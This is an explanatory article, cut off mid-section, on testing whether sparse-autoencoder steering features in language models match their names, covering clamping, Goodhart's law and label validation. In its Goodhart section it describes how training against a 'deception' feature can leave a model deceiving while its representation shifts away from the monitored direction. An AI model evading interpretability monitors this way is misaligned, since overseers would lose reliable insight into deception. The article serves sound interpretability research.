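# Can a Steering Feature Be Trusted? Testing Whether an Interpretable Feature Does What Its Name Says

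## What a steering feature is and why its name may mislead

A steering feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers have linked to a concept, such as deception or a famous bridge, and can strengthen or weaken to change what the model writes. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, have collected millions of candidate features and given many of them short names. The names are usually based on the texts in which the features are active. But people who use a feature tend to want to know what will happen when they turn it up, turn it down or train a model with it in mind, and they can't learn that from the name alone.

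### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its own contribution to it. Anything a researcher adds to the residual stream at one layer therefore becomes part of the input to all later layers.

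The individual numbers in the residual stream don't mean much by themselves. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about how a model represents concepts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can store more concepts than it has numbers per token, because a space with very many dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than dimensions. A feature here means a direction that represents a concept, or a learned unit that stands for such a direction. The paper calls both hypotheses useful in practice but concedes that the theory "isn't that tested".

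One way to find a direction is to train a probe. Researchers collect texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, record the model's activations on both, and fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. They need a new set of examples for each concept, and they can only find concepts they thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a small network with two layers, and its training task is to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large dictionary. Each unit, or latent, is a candidate feature. The first layer, the encoder, computes how active unit $i$ is on an activation $\mathbf{x}$:

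$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which the feature adds to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ whenever it is active. Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token.

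Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ determines when the feature turns on, and the decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is what a researcher adds when steering. Training links them, because a feature that turns on at the wrong times reconstructs the activation badly. But the training objective contains no term for what the language model's later layers do with $\mathbf{d}_i$. The label therefore describes the encoder's behaviour, while the steering effect depends on $\mathbf{d}_i$ and everything downstream of it.

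The dictionary is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then had in production. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

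### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest steering edit adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream at a chosen layer and token:

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream vector, $\mathbf{d}$ the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the strength. For SAE features, practitioners usually take the decoder direction for $\mathbf{d}$, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes. The push is the same whether the feature was already strong on that token or absent from it. It can also be very large. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published steering result in which $\alpha$ was about twice the length of the residual stream vector itself, so the edit outweighed the thing it was editing.

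Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues did this by splitting the residual stream into the part that the SAE rebuilds and the error it leaves over, changing one feature's value in the rebuilt part, and putting the two back together. Everything except the one feature cancels, so the edit comes to

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{r}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

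This is addition with a strength that varies by token. It adds the full amount where the feature was inactive and almost nothing where the feature's activation was already near $c$.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution. For an SAE feature, that means setting $c = 0$, which subtracts $f_i(\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ and changes nothing at tokens where the feature was already off. A direction from a probe has no encoder to supply a value, so the researcher subtracts the part of $\mathbf{r}$ that lies along the direction. Clamping below zero, unlike ablation, gives the feature a value that no text could produce, because the encoder never returns a negative number.

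Success in one of these experiments does not guarantee success in the others. For example, adding a direction may produce a behaviour that ablating the same direction leaves unchanged.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering feature dates from 21 May 2024, when Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It was one of the 34 million units in the paper's largest SAE, and nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text. When the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article was given in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, it was the most active feature on each version. Templeton and colleagues then had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, grade about a thousand activations from 0 to 3 for how well the text fitted the feature's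 description. The text fitted very well where activation was strong, but weaker activations extended to similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments in general.

When Anthropic clamped the feature to ten times its highest value in the SAE's training data, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Later that week, the company put a steered version online for 24 hours. In the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggests spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it writes a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" and took its success as a sign that the company was beginning to understand how such models work.

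The demonstration deserved much of the attention it got because the match between the feature's name and its effect confirmed a real prediction. The researchers had named the feature only from contexts where it was active, and they steered in contexts where it was not. But it was also a favourable case. Templeton and colleagues chose showcase features with straightforward interpretations and warned that these were not representative.

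The factor of ten also matters because the bridge experiment showed what a very strong push does, but not whether the feature, at its normal values, is what makes an unsteered Claude bring up the bridge. Their appendix reports that interesting results typically required values outside the range seen in the data. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text a feature tends to be active together with several related ones. The strength needed varied by feature but was mostly within ten times the maximum in either direction. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever.

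*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes from shortly after the demo, welcomes the results but warns that naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". The notes point out that when the bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues partly answer this in their paper by arguing that the largest activations affect behaviour most, so accuracy matters most there. Who is right depends on how the feature is used. Someone who uses it to monitor ordinary text will mostly see weak, loosely related activations, and clamping it to ten times its maximum goes beyond the range either side was describing.

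### The name as a hypothesis

Software collects the texts on which a feature is most active, and a person or another language model reads them and writes a label that covers them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical look at Anthropic's claims about features, stresses that automated descriptions originate this way. The label is a hypothesis about the encoder, fitted to a few extreme cases.

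Templeton and colleagues noted that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no function, so examples of what activates it do not establish a causal link to the model's behavior. One of their features was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English, so they read it as a feature for errors in code. Because this showed only what the feature responds to, they steered it to find out what it does. When they set it to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times the maximum and gave the model code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

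Most feature names are harder to check than "code error". A feature named "deception" could be active on stories about liars, on statements the model represents as false, or on replies in which the model itself is about to mislead someone. Someone who reads the twenty texts that activate the feature most strongly may not be able to tell these apart, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants an honest model. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying.

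Different features may also share a label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) finds the same wording attached to many different features, even when experts wrote the annotations with unlimited time. A sentence such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature" then doesn't identify which of the many features with that label the model uses.

It helps to ask what exactly a person is claiming when they rely on a feature. Che and Li distinguish four claims:

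- *Association*: the feature tracks the concept.
- *Control*: editing the feature changes the behaviour.
- *Sufficiency*: the feature's natural values, the ones it takes on ordinary unedited inputs, are enough to reproduce the behaviour.
- *Use*: the model's own computation depends on the feature.

A school bell illustrates the difference between association, control, sufficiency and use. The bell is associated with packing because it rings at the end of each lesson, just as the pupils pack their bags. If the caretaker rings it mid-lesson for a full minute, ten times as loud as usual, and everyone leaves the room, he has shown control, although the pupils may have taken the noise for a fire alarm. To show sufficiency, he has to ring it mid-lesson at its usual volume and see them pack as they would at the end. To test for use, he has to disconnect it and see whether they still pack on time.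 If they do, they may have been going by the clock on the wall all along, or by both clock and bell, which is one reason why use is hard to establish.

Golden Gate Claude was made by setting a feature far above its natural values. There was good evidence that the feature was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and striking evidence that it could control the model's output. Showing that a feature is sufficient for a behavior, and that the model normally uses it, requires tests at natural values. Che and Li ran such tests, which a later section covers.

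### Goodhart's law and four ways to go wrong

Inferring a steering feature's effect from its name carries a well-known risk, described by Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a steering feature, the regularity is that the feature is high when the concept is present, and steering, selecting and training all put pressure on that regularity.

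*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It considers a regulator who has a true goal $G$ but can act only on a measure $M$. To sort the risks, the following paragraphs match each mechanism to a way of relying on a feature, though none of the cited works proposes this matching.

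Regressional Goodhart comes from choosing the best of many noisy candidates. In the simplest model, the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus noise ($M = G + \text{noise}$), so choosing the highest $M$ also selects for noise. Suppose a researcher scores a thousand features on how well they seem to capture flattery and keeps the top scorer. If the scores follow a bell curve and the real differences between features are as large as the noise, then on average half of the winner's lead is luck. Even if all thousand features were equally useless, the top score would still be about three standard deviations above the mean, and with the millions of features in an SAE it would be higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of optimising the measure depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, optimising the measure can harm the goal.

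*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes that this is Goodhart's law, since the measure is no worse for the top scorers than it was before anyone selected on it. That seems fair as a point about terminology, but the researcher still has an inflated score. The usual remedy is to discount the winning score or measure the winner again. Researchers need evidence that a monitoring feature is associated with the concept it is named for, or that a steering feature controls that concept. Either way, the evidence has to come from prompts that weren't used to choose the feature.

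Extremal Goodhart arises when the measure reaches values at which nobody has observed its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give a model in which $G = M + x$ up to some threshold and $G = M + y$ beyond it, so learning the first relation isn't enough to predict the second. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and adds that the sharp change makes the extremal kind harder to anticipate. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum is extrapolation in this sense. An effect can appear outside the natural range as well as disappear there. Che and Li studied a published "unknown entity" feature that makes a model decline to answer questions, and found hardly any effect at a high but natural value and a clear one only beyond the natural range. Someone who steers this hard needs evidence of control at the strength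 they intend to use. If they want to claim that the feature produces the behaviour in ordinary operation, they need evidence of sufficiency, and results from far outside the natural range aren't evidence of that.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the learned scoring models that developers use to train chatbots. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers run long, so a scoring model that picks up on length will also reward long answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one form of this failure, metric manipulation, in which the regulator sets the metric $M$ directly and changes nothing else. This closely resembles clamping. If a "deception" feature only detects that the conversation is about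 lying, turning it down may make the model avoid the subject but lie as readily as before. Someone who edits a feature to change a behaviour therefore needs evidence of control, measured on the behaviour itself rather than its topic. The stronger claim that the model lies *because* of this feature needs evidence of use.

In the original account, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with different goals, who learns which measure the regulator relies on and acts to spoil it. The nearest counterpart for features is optimising against one, for instance by adding a penalty to training whenever a "deception" feature is active. The fit is loose because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce a penalty, has no goals. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* notes the same unevenness in the scheme itself, whose other categories are statistical while this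 one depends on agents. The result is similar, though, because gradient descent favours any change that lowers the penalty, and the model can lower it just as well by representing deception along another direction as by no longer deceiving.

Anyone who trains against a feature to remove a behaviour needs the model to be using that feature to produce the behaviour before training. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect the behaviour to disappear with the feature. They also need the feature to remain associated with the behaviour after training. No test on the original model can guarantee this, because training changes the weights the test relied on.

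## Testing the name against what activates the feature

If a feature's label is right, the feature should be active on text that contains the concept and inactive on text that doesn't. Researchers can check both before steering with the feature. Passing establishes that the feature is associated with the concept, but not the stronger claims about control, sufficiency or use. If a feature labeled "deception" fails the check, the label is wrong, and later results about that feature are about something other than deception.

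### How researchers make and score a label

Much automated labelling follows a procedure that OpenAI published in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. The project labelled neurons, the hidden units in a model's feed-forward layers, but the same steps work for SAE features. GPT-4 wrote each description from the passages that activated the neuron most, with the activation value shown beside each token. A second model, given only the description and some further text, then predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The description scores high when the predicted values rise and fall with the real ones. In a variant that needs less compute, a judge model predicts only whether the unit will be active anywhere in a passage.

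Some labelling systems generate many candidate descriptions of the same unit and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. This may well produce a better label, but the highest score is likely to be inflated by chance (regressional Goodhart), so the chosen description needs to be scored again on new text.

A single sentence can also be a poor description of a unit that responds to several things. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks the passages that activate a neuron into small conditions, each of which a test could refute, and groups similar conditions into clusters. One neuron might get two descriptions, one about causation and one about the use of prepositions, which researchers can then test separately.

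*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for feature labels. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate support if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen positive and negative examples. For stronger support, it must hold up against counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

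### Why the strongest examples mislead

The passages that activate a feature most strongly share the concept in its label, but they usually share other things too. They may all come from the same kind of document or use the same few words, and a reader who sees only these passages can't tell which shared trait the feature responds to.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron's top sentences often seemed to express a single simple concept, but when the search was repeated in a different dataset, the same neuron seemed to stand for a different concept. Directions that combined many neurons behaved the same way. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of the sentences English allows, and the top sentences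 reflect what that slice contains.

Two years later Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, re-examined the descriptions GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's project. They took each one to mean that the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to the concept and no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. They also tested whether the neurons causally carried the described concept and found little or no effect. A description can score well in OpenAI's procedure and still do badly under this strict reading, because a few very strong activations can dominate a correlation. If the description gets those right, errors on many tokens with weaker activations barely lower the score.

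More text from the same source can't always show whether a feature's name is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron in this model makes it choose the masculine *el* in Spanish. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it detects men, the model is following Spanish grammar. Every sentence in the training data fits both labels, so testing the neuron requires different sentences, such as ones about a female doctor or a male nurse. The paper also cites a real "refusal" feature, identified on text in chat format, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

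### A test on unseen text

The test starts with a written definition of the concept, including which changes to the text should not affect the feature's activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this depends on what the feature is claimed to represent. A feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking the contrast when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is removed.

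The tester then needs positive examples that were collected without looking at what activates the feature. For "deception", these could include a seller who keeps quiet about a known fault and a child who falsely blames the dog. Ideally, some would contain no words like "lie" or "trick". The examples should come from several kinds of text, because the neurons Bolukbasi studied seemed to mean different things in different datasets.

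Negative examples matter at least as much as positive ones. Random text is an easy negative because a paragraph about gardening differs from a deceptive one in almost every way. A hard negative shares the vocabulary, topic or format of the positives but lacks the concept. For a deception feature, hard negatives include an honest lecture about fraud and a witness saying something false by mistake. If the feature is as active on the lecture as on fraudulent text, "talk about deception" is a better name for it.

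The examples should also cover the whole range of activation values. The tester can divide the range into bands, draw a random sample of tokens from each and count how many fit the label. Templeton and colleagues did this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature and found that it also activated weakly on other landmarks.

Precision and recall summarize the result. Precision is the share of the feature's active tokens that have the concept, and recall is the share of tokens with the concept on which the feature is active. A tester can estimate precision by grading a random sample of active tokens. Estimating recall takes more work, because the tester has to find instances of the concept some other way, such as through human labels, and then check whether the feature is active on them.

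Precision depends heavily on how common the concept is. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and a feature is active on 90% of those tokens and on 0.5% of all others. Those rates sound excellent. In a million tokens, 1,000 have the concept and the feature is active on 900 of them. But it is also active on 0.5% of the other 999,000, which comes to 4,995. The precision is therefore

$$\frac{900}{900 + 4{,}995} \approx 15\%.$$

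On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, the same feature would have a precision of over 99%. Accuracy, the share of all tokens on which the feature is right, is also unhelpful. The feature's accuracy on the million tokens is 99.5%, but a feature that was never active would score 99.9%.

The example also shows that a label can be based on very little text. The feature is active on 5,895 tokens, and the twenty with the strongest activations make up about 0.3% of them. All twenty could illustrate the concept perfectly while about 85% of the active tokens had nothing to do with it.

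A threshold can help if the mistakes are mostly weak activations. Suppose 40% of the tokens with the concept and 0.01% of the rest activate the feature above some threshold. Counting only these gives 400 correct tokens and about 100 wrong ones, so precision rises to 80%, but recall falls from 90% to 40%. That may be acceptable for finding a few clear cases to study, but it may not be for an alarm.

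Low precision is a problem for editing as well as monitoring. Ablating the feature in the example would change the model's activations on all 5,895 tokens, most of which are unrelated to the concept in its name.

### A test case: features for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), Ma and colleagues used hard negatives to test a much more ambitious label, "reasoning". Researchers often find "reasoning" features by running a model on text that contains reasoning and text that doesn't, then picking the SAE features whose activity differs most between the two. But reasoning text also has its own vocabulary, so this method would be likely to pick a feature that responds to words such as "therefore".

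Ma and colleagues took the tokens most associated with each selected feature and inserted a few of them into text without any reasoning. This strongly activated a large share of the features. For features that a few tokens couldn't explain, they had a language model look for counterexamples, both passages without reasoning that activated the feature and passages of reasoning that did not. None of the features they analysed met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Steering with the features had little effect on benchmark results or made them slightly worse.

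The insertion test isn't conclusive alone, because a feature could respond both to real reasoning and to a few cue words. The counterexamples are harder to explain away, particularly the reasoning passages on which the feature is inactive. Even so, the result applies to features that researchers picked by contrasting two sets of texts, and some other feature or group of features may still track reasoning. This method picks out whatever most easily separates the two sets, so the negative set has to contain everything that typically accompanies the concept except the concept itself.

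### Features that miss part of their concept

Some features have good precision and recall but unexpectedly fail to activate on certain inputs that match their names. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues studied one cause, using a task with an unambiguous answer: identifying a word's first letter. They found SAE features that seemed to mean "starts with S" and were active on most words starting with S, but not on certain ones, such as "short". On those words, a more specific feature for the word itself was active and also carried the first-letter information. They call this effect "feature absorption".

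SAE training encourages a feature to stay at zero on some inputs that fit its name. Suppose the model has a direction $\mathbf{s}$ for "starts with S" and a direction $\mathbf{t}$ for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation contains $\mathbf{s}$ on an ordinary S-word and $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$ on "short". An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. Both features would then have the value 1 on "short", and the sparsity penalty is proportional to their sum, which is 2. But the SAE could instead give the second feature the decoder direction $(\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t})/\sqrt{2}$ and keep the first at zero on "short". The second feature would then reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty would be lower.

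The encoder can keep the first feature off on "short". With encoder weights $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{t}$, the feature's value is 1 on $\mathbf{s}$ and $1 - 1 = 0$ on $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$. The SAE has in effect learned the rule "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". The top examples don't show this exception, because it appears only among texts where the feature is inactive.

Chanin and colleagues found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate the problem. It can arise wherever one concept implies another, including with concepts people want to monitor. For example, a general "deception" feature might be inactive on insurance fraud because a feature for insurance fraud has absorbed the general signal. In a related problem, feature splitting, several features each cover part of a concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that, because of both problems, an inactive feature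 does not necessarily mean the information is absent.

A tester can train a probe for the same concept and look for inputs where the probe detects the concept but the feature is inactive. On those inputs, some other feature may be representing the concept. If the same few features are repeatedly active there, it makes sense to test the whole group under the label instead of the single feature.

### How much of the feature comes from the SAE

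The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed, and then matched up the features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only about 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. This suggests that SAEs do not simply uncover a fixed list of features in the model.

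The effect appeared in three language models and with several SAE designs. It was stronger in TopK SAEs, a popular design that keeps a fixed number $K$ of features active on each token, than in SAEs like the one described earlier, which combine ReLU with a penalty on the feature values.

The choice of $K$ can matter too. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data with 128 known true features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $K = 20$ and 23.4% with $K = 50$. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers can't check their choice of $K$ this way.

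A feature that appears in only one training run can still have an accurate label. If it passes the tests on unseen text, it tracks its concept, and someone can use that particular SAE to monitor or steer. But appearing in only one run weakens the inference that the model itself has a distinct "deception" unit, since another run might divide the same activations differently. Recurrence doesn't prove the label is right, because two SAEs can both learn a feature for words about lying rather than deception itself. Anyone publishing a claim about the model should repeat the search with a few seeds and test the name again each time.

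A more radical check uses untrained models. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a study in which Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to transformers with randomly initialised weights. In several of the settings they tested, the SAE features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models.

Text has a lot of structure before any model processes it. Even a network with random weights turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word and a labelling system can describe it correctly. One hypothesis is that the input already packs many sparse concepts together and that random networks largely preserve this packing.

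Feature labels may be accurate, but a high average score for them is poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned to compute. For a fair comparison, researchers can run the whole pipeline on a randomised copy of the model and check what the trained one adds. The difference is most likely to show in features for abstract concepts, which a single word can't trigger. Random weights are much more likely to produce a feature that responds only to the word "bridge" than one that also responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in other languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did.

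### The case that neurons are already clean

The problems with SAEs would matter less if researchers could name the model's own neurons instead. Most gave up on this because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call this polysemanticity and usually explain it by superposition.

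On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who worked on the OpenAI labelling project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, says about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The OpenAI project had counted only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

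Cammarata's explanation is that neurons come to detect more things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". His best-known example is an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, so the face and the shell are useful hard negatives.

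The newsletter thezvi quotes another case from the essay, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

A label that fails a test doesn't necessarily mean the feature is messy, because the person who wrote the label may not have looked hard enough. Hyperdimensional's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which come from Italy. But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, since an ingenious person could find a theme for almost any list. Researchers can test a theme by using it to predict new cases. If this neuron doesn't respond to Italian coffee machines, or does respond to German sports cars, the theme was only a summary of the list.

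Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. About 97% of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but he looked at strong activations in relatively small samples. The jump from 1.7% to 90% also compares different models and standards, as thezvi notes. The Hindustan Times reports a somewhat closer comparison, in which Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project. The margin of error from sampling is about four percentage points, but the definition of "one main meaning" is a bigger source of doubt.

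A month later, Goodfire published a more formal test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the negative examples were random text, which is easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues also document a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second mode for "Tornado". Random passages would seldom mention a tornado, so this test would seldom show whether a description had missed that mode.

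The simulation test by Tigges and colleagues is more demanding. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and the test measures how much of that damage disappears when activations predicted from the neuron's description replace the real ones. For strong activations, the descriptions undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that strong activations are the easiest to describe and the ones the model depends on most.

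Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls Cammarata's essay interesting in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, but he objects that its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. In the Hindustan Times report, he raises the more basic objection that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee that their picture is complete. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan when active together with a neuron for socks, and no description of either neuron would reveal this.

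Nanda's point holds even if Cammarata's figures are right, because those figures describe neurons one at a time. The number of neurons to consider together may also grow with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold.

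For someone with a single named feature, it is more useful to test whether the feature detects what its name describes better than simple alternatives do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A tester can run the same comparison on any feature. If a search for the word "lie" finds deception as well as the "deception" feature does, there is very little reason to trust the name.

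Even an accurate description of what activates a unit can leave out how the unit affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers only the inputs that activate it and doesn't mention the name John.

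## Telling features that detect a concept from features that produce it

The description of the neuron that promotes "John" was accurate, but it left out the neuron's effect on the model's output. SAE features can have the same problem, because their labels describe what activates the encoder, while steering uses the decoder direction. So a label can pass every test on unseen text and still be wrong about what steering with the feature will do.

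### Why a correct label isn't enough

Suppose that whenever a prompt mentions an invented country, the activation contains 10 units along a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and 1 unit along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$, both of length 1. Later layers ignore $\mathbf{u}$, but $\mathbf{v}$ makes the model more likely to admit that it doesn't know the place. SAE training only rewards rebuilding the activation, so a feature for invented countries would get the decoder direction

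$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{10\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.995\,\mathbf{u} + 0.0995\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The feature detects invented countries perfectly, and "invented country" is the right name for it. But when a researcher adds $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$, only about $0.1\alpha$ of it is along $\mathbf{v}$, the direction that affects the answer. To add 5 units along $\mathbf{v}$, the researcher also has to add 50 along $\mathbf{u}$, five times as much as the prompt produces naturally.

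Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction, but in a way its label doesn't suggest. For example, a feature for a word can signal that the word has just appeared in the text, rather than cause the model to write it.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compare two features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The first, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly after the words "She saw a", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The second, in layer 22, has a decoder direction that points towards "hair". Amplifying it moderately worked much better, and the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

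Arad and colleagues call features like the "primary" one *input features*, because they mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads. Features like the "hair" one are *output features*, which mainly influence the tokens the model generates. A feature gets a score for each role, and both scores use a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The researchers find these tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the decoder direction. In normal use, that step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

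For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and collect the most active token from each in a set $T$. The score is the share of these tokens that are also on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the value of whichever feature is most active there. They then find the token from $\ell$ that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

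$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The output score is roughly the rise in probability of the token the feature promotes most, because the bracket is almost 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. A token with probability $p$ can't rank lower than about $1/p$, and for such a token $1/p$ is small compared with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

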